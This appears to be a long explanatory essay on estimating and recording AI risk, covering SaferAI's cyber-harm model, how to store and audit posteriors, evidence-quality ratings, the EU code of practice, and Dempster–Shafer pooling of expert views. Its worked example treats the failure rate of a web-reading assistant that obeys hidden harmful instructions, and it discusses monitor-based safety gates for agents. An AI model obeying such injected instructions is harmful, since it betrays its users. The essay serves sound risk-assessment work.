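The "current" results come from simulations run in October 2025. The simulations use Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and an OpenAI coding agent's score on BountyBench, which tests whether an AI can find real software flaws.

The team used a rough method to convert a score into a setting for the model. The OpenAI agent solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, so the team credited the agent with the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105; including the 15th would have brought the total to 120. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The public BountyBench results also lacked newer systems, so the setting probably understated the best AI even at the time.

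Far more capable systems have come out since. The September 2026 workshop report cites the December 2025 papers for SaferAI's method and results and gives no newer estimates. Workshop participants generally wanted risk model developers to update their models when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI, and not only on fixed dates. By that standard, these estimates are overdue for revision. Entering new benchmark scores will work only until an AI solves the hardest tasks. After that, the risk estimate stays the same however much the AI improves.

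### Could yearly losses prove it wrong?

If a model predicts that AI raises damage tenfold but yearly losses show no effect, Murray and colleagues would take this as significant evidence against the model and review its inputs.

The check depends on poor loss figures. Victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and they can report only those they notice. Sources also disagree widely about the same statistic. Murray and colleagues put the cost of cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the title of the article they cite gives a possible $1.2 to $1.5 trillion. Other researchers are also working on the problem, for example in a March 2026 technical report on global cybercrime damages in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series.

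Poor loss data could still refute a prediction of a large rise. Suppose each year's loss estimate has a 90% range of a factor of three either way, and the errors in different years are independent. If the estimates show no change, the evidence favors no rise over a tenfold rise by about 20 to one, but over a twofold rise by only 1.3 to one. Measuring losses the same way every year would help, because a constant bias cancels out in the comparison.

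Changing defenses make SaferAI's prediction harder to test, because it assumes that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of unrestricted AI while defenses stay the same. If only a fifth of the attackers use such AI, a tenfold rise becomes a 2.8-fold rise. If better defenses also stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded, it becomes 1.4-fold. So if the tenfold rise didn't appear, a supporter of the model could attribute this to limited AI use or better defenses, unless someone had measured both. Jackson and colleagues add that the comparison with a world without AI will get harder as criminals adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

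Rare disasters complicate the check further. If one successful attack in 1,000 costs $100 million and the rest cost about $150,000 each, the 300 successful attacks in the first table still have an expected cost of $75 million. But in about three years out of four, no such disaster happens and losses are about $45 million, so losses well below the expected figure would be normal even if the estimate was exactly right. The gap could be much larger for attacks on infrastructure. One GovAI report describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record.

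Smaller predictions would be easier to test. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before uplift studies, in which people attempt tasks with and without AI. If a model correctly predicts that AI raises the success rate at one step from 50% to 70%, a study with 100 attempts in each group would have a more than 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Such a study couldn't test how many criminals will take up ransomware, so the team suggests monitoring security firms' data for that. One of the team's models predicts that attacks per ransomware gang will rise once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the rise should be large enough for those firms to notice. This prediction would be properly falsifiable if it gave the size of the rise and a deadline.

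Readers can audit the model more easily than they can refute it, because the team published a sample scenario that gives a reason for each value and warns where the source material was weak. SaferAI also tested its review process. It replaced three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario with false ones, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. For a value the team had raised from 50% to 85%, the reviewer suggested 60%. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false.

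### Estimating the parts or the whole

A simpler approach would be to describe a new AI system to experts and ask how much damage it will do. Experts who consider the whole question can allow for things that SaferAI's model leaves out, such as new criminals attracted by the money, victims spending more on defense after heavy losses, and kinds of attack that nobody has used before. Murray and colleagues concede that splitting a question into narrow parts will miss some real possibilities, and that experts may picture different mechanisms for each part, so the combined answer may not describe any coherent attack.

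Experts can also agree on every factor but disagree about the total because they disagree about how the factors combine. The organizers chose how to combine them when they designed the model, so the final distribution doesn't show this disagreement.

On the other hand, narrow questions are easier to answer, and experts answering them are more likely to have the same crime in mind. An expert who estimates the total directly still has to combine the factors, but does so without writing anything down. A company also can't use a total alone to decide which step of an attack to defend against. SaferAI has not yet compared the two approaches, but it could ask the same experts for both kinds of estimate. If they directly estimated a threefold rise but their separate answers multiplied to a tenfold one, their reasons might show whether the model lacked something or the experts had underestimated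 how the factors compound.

Participants in the workshop doubted that more detail is worthwhile when there is so little data. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might depend on each other, and a model with ten factors has 45. Jackson and colleagues favor building several models with different structures. Even if two models give different estimates of the total damage, the same defense may prevent the most damage in both, which is enough to guide spending. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a model covering only some of the possible attacks may give a lower bound on the risk, which makes it a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe.

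Murray and colleagues recommend using their estimates for comparisons but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, much as American regulators did with the reactor study in 1979. Comparisons are reliable only if the errors affect both sides equally, and here they may not. The simulated experts matched the human experts on probabilities but gave much lower estimates of quantities. A ranking of where AI helps criminals most, if based on the simulated experts' answers, would probably give too much weight to the steps of an attack and too little to the number of attacks and the damage each one does.

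## Storing and publishing the whole estimate

Anyone updating SaferAI's October 2025 estimates needs the distribution for each factor, the links between the factors and the reason for each value, not just the dollar totals. People who want to check an estimate or combine it with one of their own need much the same things.

### Four ways to store a posterior

Ana's prior for a system's failure rate was Beta(1, 9), and after 20 tests without a failure her posterior was Beta(1, 29). She could store that result in at least four ways.

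| Form | What Ana's file would hold | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Named distribution | Beta(1, 29) | The evidence, and links to other inputs |
| Quantiles | 5th percentile 0.2%, median 2.4%, 95th percentile 9.8% | The tails, the exact mean, the evidence, and links to other inputs |
| Joint simulation samples | 10,000 rows, with a column for each input | The evidence, and most rare events |
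| Prior plus evidence | Beta(1, 9), then 20 tests with no failures | A ready-made answer, which users must calculate |

A named distribution takes up one line, and anyone can calculate any percentile from it. It is exact if the posterior belongs to the named family, as Ana's does, but many posteriors don't. Suppose an analyst thinks a safety filter is equally likely to work, with a failure rate of 1%, or not work, with a failure rate of 20%. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance is close to Beta(1, 8.4). It puts roughly 40% of the probability on failure rates between 5% and 15%, which the analyst had ruled out.

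Quantiles are easy to read and can roughly describe a distribution of any shape. But three quantiles don't show how extreme the values in the tails are. If the worst 5% of Ana's distribution were all moved to a failure rate of 100%, her three quantiles would stay the same, but the mean would rise from 3.3% to 7.7%.

Storing each input's quantiles separately also loses information about how the inputs depend on each other. Suppose criminals make either 100 or 1,000 attempts a year, and either 1% or 10% of attempts succeed, with even odds for each. If the two inputs are independent, the expected number of successes is about 30 a year. It is about 51 if the higher number of attempts always occurs with the higher success rate, and 10 if it always occurs with the lower one. The stored quantiles are identical in all three cases. Storing each input as a separate named distribution loses the same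 information. Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

Joint samples show how quantities vary together, because each row records one complete run of the simulation. If high numbers of attempts tend to occur with high success rates, the two appear in the same rows. In a model like SaferAI's, a column naming the expert used in each run would let a reader recalculate the result without that expert.

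Samples represent rare events poorly. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per run has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 rows. Updating can fail for a similar reason. A user can update samples by giving more weight to the rows that fit the new evidence best, but this works only if enough rows fit. If Ana's system failed 10 of its next 20 tests, her posterior mean would rise to 22%, but only about seven of 10,000 samples from Beta(1, 29) are above that.

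If the file includes the prior and each piece of evidence, a user can start from a different prior, drop a disputed test or add a new one. The file also has to include the rule that connects the evidence to the estimate, because 20 clean tests are much weaker evidence if they are all copies of one test. An expert's judgment may not follow such a rule, in which case the analyst can only store the answer and the expert's reasons.

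Later analysts can't recover details that the original team never recorded. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a company can learn from old logs about a proposed safety gate, which would stop an AI agent when a monitor rates an action as too risky. Suppose the gate would have stopped an agent at the third of four actions. It would have prevented harm at the fourth action but not at the second. If the log records only that harm occurred, analysts can't tell these cases apart, however many episodes the log covers. In the paper's tests, leaving out the timing of harm raised the certified upper limit on harm under the new gate by up to 2.5 times.

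For most estimates, the best master copy is the prior plus the evidence. The analyst can use it to generate joint samples for other modelers and a few quantiles for everyone else, but nobody can recover the evidence from the quantiles.

### One complete record

Ana's estimate takes about a page. In this invented version, the system is an assistant that reads web pages, and a failure means obeying a harmful instruction hidden in one.

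| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | In what share of attempts does the assistant obey a hidden harmful instruction? |
| Unit | Failures per attempt, one attempt per page |
| Date | November 2, 2026 |
| Conditions | Model 3.1, default settings, safeguards on, pages in English |
| Prior | Beta(1, 9), Ana's judgment before testing, worth ten observations |
| Evidence | Batch A-17: 20 tests, 0 failures, October 30, with a link to the full log |
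| Posterior | Beta(1, 29): mean 3.3%, median 2.4%, 95th percentile 9.8% |
| Assumptions | Tests are independent, test pages resemble real attacks, and graders notice every failure |
| Author | Ana |
| Version | 1.1, which adds batch A-17 to version 1.0 (prior only) |
| Revise if | Four or more of the next 20 tests fail, or the developer changes the model or safeguards |

Stating the question and unit keeps readers from confusing risk per use with risk per year. Readers can tell from the conditions when the estimate stops applying, for instance because the developer has released model 3.2.

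Ana chose the last entry by calculation. Under Beta(1, 29), the chance of four or more failures in the next 20 tests is about 2%. One failure would need only a routine update, to Beta(2, 48) with a mean of 4%. Four failures would raise the mean to 10%, but they would also be surprising enough for Ana to ask whether an assumption had failed. For example, the new pages might use a trick that the old ones didn't. Because she wrote the number down beforehand, she can't decide afterward that four failures were expected.

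### Counting the same tests twice

Suppose Ana publishes only "Beta(1, 29)" and separately sends her test log to an outside team. The team takes her published estimate as its prior, adds the 20 clean tests in the log and gets Beta(1, 49). Ana's estimate already included those 20 tests, so the team has counted them twice.

| | Correct | Tests counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Beta(1, 29) | Beta(1, 49) |
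| Mean | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Median | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 95th percentile | 9.8% | 5.9% |

If a company releases a system only when the 95th percentile is below 6%, this mistake would get the system released. Nobody could find the mistake from Beta(1, 49) alone, because 40 different clean tests would correctly give the same distribution. A reviewer with the full record would see batch A-17 listed twice.

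Batches can also partly overlap. If 12 of the second team's 20 tests were in Ana's batch, only eight are new, and the right posterior is Beta(1, 37), with a mean of 2.6%. To work this out, the teams need an identifier for each test as well as for each batch.

Priors can be counted twice too. Suppose another team starts from Ana's prior and runs 30 new tests without a failure. Together, the two teams have one prior and 50 clean tests, which gives Beta(1, 59). Multiplying their posteriors gives Beta(1, 67) instead, because it counts Ana's prior twice. The error is small here because the prior is worth only ten observations. With Ben's prior, worth 1,000, the same error would nearly double the apparent amount of evidence.

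### A small public registry

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Estimates Registry* is a public collection of estimates for people who delegate tasks to AI systems. The estimates include how often different kinds of AI component fail, how much damage failures do and how far safeguards reduce the risk. Each entry has fields for a point estimate, a distribution, a confidence level, a source and the date of the last review.

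The registry uses Squiggle for its distributions, a notation in which "beta(10, 100)" stands for a Beta distribution with a mean of about 9%. Squiggle includes mixtures, so it could store the example of the filter that either works or doesn't. The Delegation Risk Framework argues that point estimates lead to poor decisions near critical thresholds and make it hard to tell which uncertainties matter most.

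Its five fields are a clear improvement on a bare percentage, but they have no separate place for the prior, the individual pieces of evidence or the observation that would trigger a revision. A user who updates an entry on public incident data therefore risks double-counting incidents that the entry's author already used. The links between entries are also missing, because each entry has its own distribution.

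The confidence level runs from "speculative", for placeholders not yet suitable for decisions, to "high", for entries supported by either substantial data or expert consensus. These are very different grounds, since experts can agree when there are hardly any data.

### Rating the evidence beside the number

Several older systems rate evidence in more detail. One is NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree), which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed in 1990. The numeral, unit and spread are the familiar parts of a measurement. The assessment is a judgment of how far to trust them, for example that the figure is probably optimistic. For the pedigree, experts rate how the number was produced, scoring it from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria, such as the quality of the data and the rigor of the method. Each level has a written description.

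Ana might report her estimate as "3.3; percent of attempts; 0.2 to 9.8; probably optimistic, because real attackers will try harder than the testers did; data 1, method 3." *Towards a Synthesis*, which applies NUSAP to three environmental case studies, explains that the usual analysis of uncertain parameters gives only partial insight into a much more complex mass of uncertainties. Pedigree scores can help readers spot an input that has a large effect on the result but is poorly supported. Averaging the scores is risky because a 0 for data and a 4 for method average to 2, even though a rigorous method can't make up for having no data.

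Medical researchers use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems: imprecise results, inconsistent results, risk of bias, evidence that is only indirectly relevant, and unpublished studies. They can also raise it, for example when the effect is very large (*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*).

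The certainty rating depends on the claim. In one review, corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. Guyatt and colleagues explain that reviewers would not mark this evidence down for imprecision if the claim is that the drugs prevent some deaths, because the whole interval is above zero. They would mark it down if the claim is that the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, because part of the interval is below 10. Similarly, Ana's 90% interval supports the claim that the failure rate is below 10% but not the claim that it is below 5%. A label such as "moderate certainty" is therefore of little use without the claim next to it.

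GRADE's category for indirect evidence is useful for AI, because laboratory tests are only indirect evidence about real use. But GRADE's starting points work poorly for AI catastrophes, because they favor randomized trials, which nobody can run on a catastrophe. Nearly every estimate would end up at "very low", so the rating would not help readers tell better estimates from worse ones.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven and colleagues developed a rating called strength of knowledge, which doesn't depend on trials. A presentation from Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR's *representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, gives five criteria:

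- how reasonable the assumptions are
- how much reliable data there is
- how far experts from different schools agree
- how well people understand the phenomena involved
- how thoroughly anyone has examined the knowledge itself

Knowledge is rated strong if it does well on all of these criteria, and otherwise moderate or weak. Another question in the presentation is whether the analysts have assessed the risk that their assumptions are wrong.

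If Ben's thousand observations came from last year's version of the system, this rating would be "weak" despite his narrow interval. Wilson and colleagues add that strength of knowledge differs from the quality of the assessment. A careful analyst with little data can produce a good assessment based on weak knowledge. Analysts would have a reason to avoid giving a "weak" rating if it counted against them.

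All these ratings become harder to use when a report combines many estimates. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, calls for more debate about how well strength of knowledge works in such broad strategic reports. One cautious solution is to give the whole result the rating of its weakest part. A review of concussion treatments, *Nonpharmacological Treatment of Persistent Postconcussion Symptoms in Adults*, based its overall GRADE rating for each clinical question on the lowest rating for the primary outcome. In a model with ten inputs, this rule would let one poorly known but unimportant input determine the overall rating, so an analyst should apply it only to the inputs that affect the answer most.

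### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet some of their legal duties under the AI Act. Its rules cover much of Ana's record.

| Part of the record | What a company that signs agrees to provide |
|---|---|
| Estimate | The probability and severity of harm, as a distribution, score, matrix or other adequate format |
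| Evidence | All relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation |
| Assumptions | An explanation of uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model |
| Revision trigger | Foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold |
| Version | A version number, the date and a log of what changed and why |

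The rule on the estimate itself is the loosest. A company may give a probability distribution, but a single word such as "moderate" or "critical" is also acceptable, as is "Probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". The Code does not require companies to attach numbers to these words or to state a prior. Anthropic's "low" would be an acceptable format, although the company would still have to justify it.

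The Code is more demanding about the reasons for accepting a risk. A company must include a safety margin for errors in its assessment, and when setting that margin it must consider how accurate similar past assessments were. It can judge their accuracy only if it has kept its old estimates. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the next risk tier, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Since the tiers must be measurable, outsiders could score these forecasts if companies published them.

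The public will see much less than the regulator. Companies give the EU's AI Office their full reports, with no redactions unless national security law requires them. With some exceptions, they update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing a model. They publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The European Commission lets them remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office could therefore detect that a company had counted a batch of tests twice, but a reader of the summary probably could not.

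### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Organizations often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

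| | Number only | With a range | With a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the number alone and the number with a range could be due to chance, but the sentence clearly lowered trust. Across the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

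Another experiment, with 1,200 people, compared seven ways of stating the uncertainty. Adding the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but readers didn't notice that the figure was uncertain. A range without a central figure lowered trust in the number. In an experiment on migration with a nationally representative sample, people reacted to the uncertainty the same way whatever they thought of immigration.

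The last experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers of an article read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, while others read "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. Van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving a central figure with a range. Stating the uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the five experiments.

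These results are encouraging for publishing AI risk estimates, but they concern measured facts in Britain, not forecasts of disasters. The unemployment range in the first experiment was only 5% either way, and a second experiment doubled its width with little effect. An estimate of AI risk may run from 0.1% to 10%, and readers might react differently to a range that wide. The comparison between ranges and sentences may also be slightly unfair, since a separate sentence is easier to notice than a range in brackets.

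Ratings of evidence quality had a clearer effect. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic on how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. People told the evidence was "low" quality trusted the information a quarter of a standard deviation less than people who saw no rating. People told it was "high" quality responded about the same as those who saw no rating.

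Readers therefore seem to treat unlabeled evidence as good evidence. If the same holds for AI, they trust a bare "10%" more than they should, and are right to trust it somewhat less when it carries a "weak knowledge" label. But Schneider and colleagues also found, in one of their two experiments, that the "low" label made people less willing to wear eye protection. A precaution can be worth taking even on weak evidence, and fewer people may take it if the warning labels the evidence honestly. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

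### What full records cost

Filling in Ana's table would take about an hour. Keeping the logs usable, giving every test an identifier and revising the record when the system changes would take more work. For a model with dozens of inputs, that is a substantial job, so a full record makes most sense when a decision depends on the estimate or when other people will build on it. The Code lets small companies report in less detail. Software can do some of the work. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a workbook that stores the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate and produces a summary automatically.

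Secrecy is a harder problem, because a full log of attacks on an AI system could help attackers. Companies already redact their risk reports. A company can still publish the structure of the record, listing each withheld item and the reason for withholding it. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each test log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Readers couldn't reconstruct the log from the code, but an auditor could later confirm that the company hadn't changed the log. Two teams that fingerprinted each test the same way could find overlaps without showing each other the tests. Someone would still need permission to read the logs and judge whether the tests were any good. Touzet and colleagues say it is still unsettled who should audit AI risk models and how companies should share the results.

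A detailed record can also make a guess look like a measurement. Ana's "95th percentile 9.8%" has two digits but depends on a prior she chose by judgment. If she had started from Beta(1, 1), the same 20 tests would have given a mean of 4.5% and a 95th percentile of 13%. Publishing the result under two or three reasonable priors would show readers how much of the estimate comes from the tests.

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands, such as one for each factor of ten, when data are scarce. Bands avoid false precision, but reporting only one discards information. Ana's mean falls in the band from 1% to 10%, yet her posterior gives a 30% chance that the true rate is outside it. She could instead publish the probability of each band: 25% that the failure rate is below 1%, 70% that it is between 1% and 10%, and 5% that it is higher. She would keep the exact distribution in the record for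 people who need to calculate with it.

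## Reporting ignorance separately from probability

Ana could put a probability on each band because she had 20 tests and was willing to state a prior. An expert asked about an AI catastrophe has no such tests. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that experts report their ignorance as a separate number. His proposal uses evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

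### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. How strongly should you expect a star on the next roll?

| Measure | Reasoning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | One side in six certainly has a star | 1/6, or 17% |
| Plausibility | Only two sides certainly have no star | 4/6, or 67% |
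| Probability | One of the three sides seen has a star | 1/3, or 33% |

Belief is the weight of evidence that supports a claim. Plausibility is the total weight minus the weight of evidence against the claim. The gap between them measures how much you don't know.

Lohn represents an expert's view of AI catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. An expert with evenly balanced evidence would report [0.5, 0.5, 0] and one with no evidence would report [0, 0, 1], although both might give a probability of 50%.

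Evidence theory can report ignorance separately from probability because it lets an analyst give weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes an engineer who thinks there is a 30% chance that component A caused a failure and knows nothing about the other two suspects, B and C. A conventional analysis might give B and C 35% each, which are precise figures for parts the engineer has never studied. Evidence theory assigns the 70% to "B or C", so component B has a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of 70%.

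### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% and expert B puts it at 20%. If neither reports any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Lohn treats the experts as independent sources and multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's.

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
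| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to one. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71 = 0.042, and Plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule, which the computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed, counts the conflict as ignorance instead. This gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

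If two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and neither reports any ignorance, Dempster's rule combines their estimates into 4.2%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer with a starting probability of 50%. Both estimates are below 50%, so each counts as evidence against a catastrophe, and the rule adds that evidence together. But if both experts had started at 10%, and separate discoveries had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, Bayes' theorem would give 28%.

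Both rules also assume independence, which is doubtful for AI experts who have read the same papers. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which raises each weight to a power and then multiplies the results. When two experts count equally and neither assigns any weight to ignorance, this is the geometric mean of odds that Bates used, and it gives 17%.

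The result depends even more on what the analyst does with the remaining 85% and 80%. Lohn works through two other readings. In one, the analyst treats the experts as ignorant about everything except their case for catastrophe. In the other, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance.

| Reading of "15%" and "20%" | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
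|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two percentages can therefore produce a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32. An analyst can't choose between these readings from the percentages alone, so somebody has to ask the experts.

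### The same Belief with probabilities 250 times apart

Lohn applies the triplets to the skeptics and concerned participants whose starting medians were 0.1% and 25%. To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves ignorance out:

p = C/(C + N).

For the die, this gives the expected 1/3. For the two groups, it allows a surprising possibility.

| | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
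|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

With these triplets, the groups would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows. More evidence of danger would then be a poor way to settle the argument, because what the groups would lack is evidence of safety.

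Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility and doubts that the groups actually had the same Belief. Nobody asked either group for a triplet, but the concerned participants cited cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out others, which suggests a high C. The skeptics' view that the world changes slowly suggests a high N.

The concerned triplet is also fragile because its 25% comes from evidence with a total weight of 0.002. Moving 0.001 from ignorance to C would raise the probability to 50%, so someone who held this triplet would have little reason to defend 25%.

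### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn's formula fails when all the evidence points one way. The triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75] describes an expert with some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a lot of ignorance. Lohn suggests that the concerned group may have meant something like this. The formula gives a probability of 0.25/0.25 = 1, which treats catastrophe as certain on weak evidence. Likewise, someone who had seen only one side of the die, with a star on it, would conclude that every roll must produce a star.

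Philippe Smets favored splitting the ignorance evenly between the outcomes. *A new probabilistic transformation of belief mass assignment* (2008) gives the general formula, which for a triplet is C + I/2. Here that comes to 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. According to *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015), Smets justified the split by the principle of insufficient reason, which treats outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer one.

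In a footnote, Lohn remarks that ignorance is "effectively a uniform prior", meaning a starting probability of 50%. A method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl makes it possible to check this. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, translates a triplet into Bayesian terms by treating C + I as the probability of the evidence if the catastrophe is coming and N + I as its probability if it isn't. With a 50% prior, Bayes' theorem gives

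p = (C + I)/(1 + I),

which is 1/1.75 = 0.571 for this triplet. The footnote and Lohn's formula therefore disagree, and they match only when there is no ignorance or when C equals N.

| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Even split | 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 100% | 62.5% | 57% |
| No evidence, [0, 0, 1] | Undefined | 50% | 50% |

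The choice also changes the 250-fold example. With an even split, the same two triplets give probabilities of 25% and 50%, which differ only by a factor of two. The groups could still share a Belief of 0.05% and have probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, but the skeptics' triplet would have to be [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001], meaning they would be claiming to know almost everything relevant.

Specialists disagree about which conversion is right. In *On the plausibility transformation method*, Cobb and Shenoy defend the formula that matches the 50% prior and argue that the even split sometimes gives results that appear inconsistent with Dempster's rule. *The intersection probability* (2022) cites a proof that their version can replace the original whenever an analyst later uses Dempster's rule to combine it with ordinary probabilities, which is useful for anyone who expects to add a prior later. All three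 methods discard the ignorance that the triplet recorded, so an expert who converts a triplet should also publish the original.

### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1984, Lotfi Zadeh objected to Dempster's rule with an example in which one doctor assigns 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumor, while another assigns 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 falls on pairs of diagnoses that contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards that weight and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the tumor becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

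Yager's rule gives the tumor a Belief of 0.0001 and counts nearly everything else as ignorance. This is safer, but it discards the doctors' agreement that a tumor is unlikely.

Defenders of Dempster's rule say the problem is in the inputs. Rolf Haenni argued in a 2005 reply that the error lay in how Zadeh modeled the situation, and Boivin (2022) follows him in *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*. In Zadeh's model, each doctor gives the other's diagnosis zero weight, which mathematically means it is impossible. Boivin instead assumes only that at least one doctor is right. The Belief that the patient has meningitis or a concussion is then 98%, and the tumor's Plausibility is 2%.

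Allowing for a little unreliability also helps. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives Beliefs of about 47% each for meningitis and concussion, and 1% for the tumor. Because such a modest change lowers the Belief in the tumor from 100% to 1%, the rule is dangerous to use on experts who never say "I don't know".

Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, set a stricter test. An analyst can combine two sources only if both could be right about every case in the same population. Lohn's experts fail this test. If A labels 15 of 100 possible futures as catastrophes and B labels 20, they must contradict each other on at least five. If A had labeled five of the other futures "could be either", they would pass. The test is too strict for everyday use, since it rejects any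 two experts who give different probabilities and admit no ignorance. But it shows that the problem arises when an analyst takes "15%" to mean that the other 85 futures are certainly not catastrophes.

### Belief measures proof, not truth

Pearl's main criticism is that Belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be far from the probability that the claim is true. A technician repairing a circuit wants to know which part is probably faulty, even if nobody can prove it.

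In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter will guess by tossing a coin. Before Paul learns the filling, the Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees it. Learning the filling, whether ham or turkey, raises the Belief to 50%, because one side of the coin would then guarantee a win. Someone who acted on Belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, although the chance of winning was 50% all along.

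Belief also leaves out how common the event is. When the two experts' remaining weight went to ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe was 0.32. In Pearl's translation, support of that strength multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − 0.32), or 1.47. A reader who started at 1% should therefore move only to about 1.5%, far below the 32% that a policymaker would assume by treating Belief as a minimum probability.

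Lohn quotes an abstract in which Pearl praises Belief and Plausibility as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the next sentence, Pearl writes that the available methods for combining evidence cannot use this richness. Lohn also explains the gap between Belief and Plausibility as a measure of ignorance, and Pearl denies that it is one.

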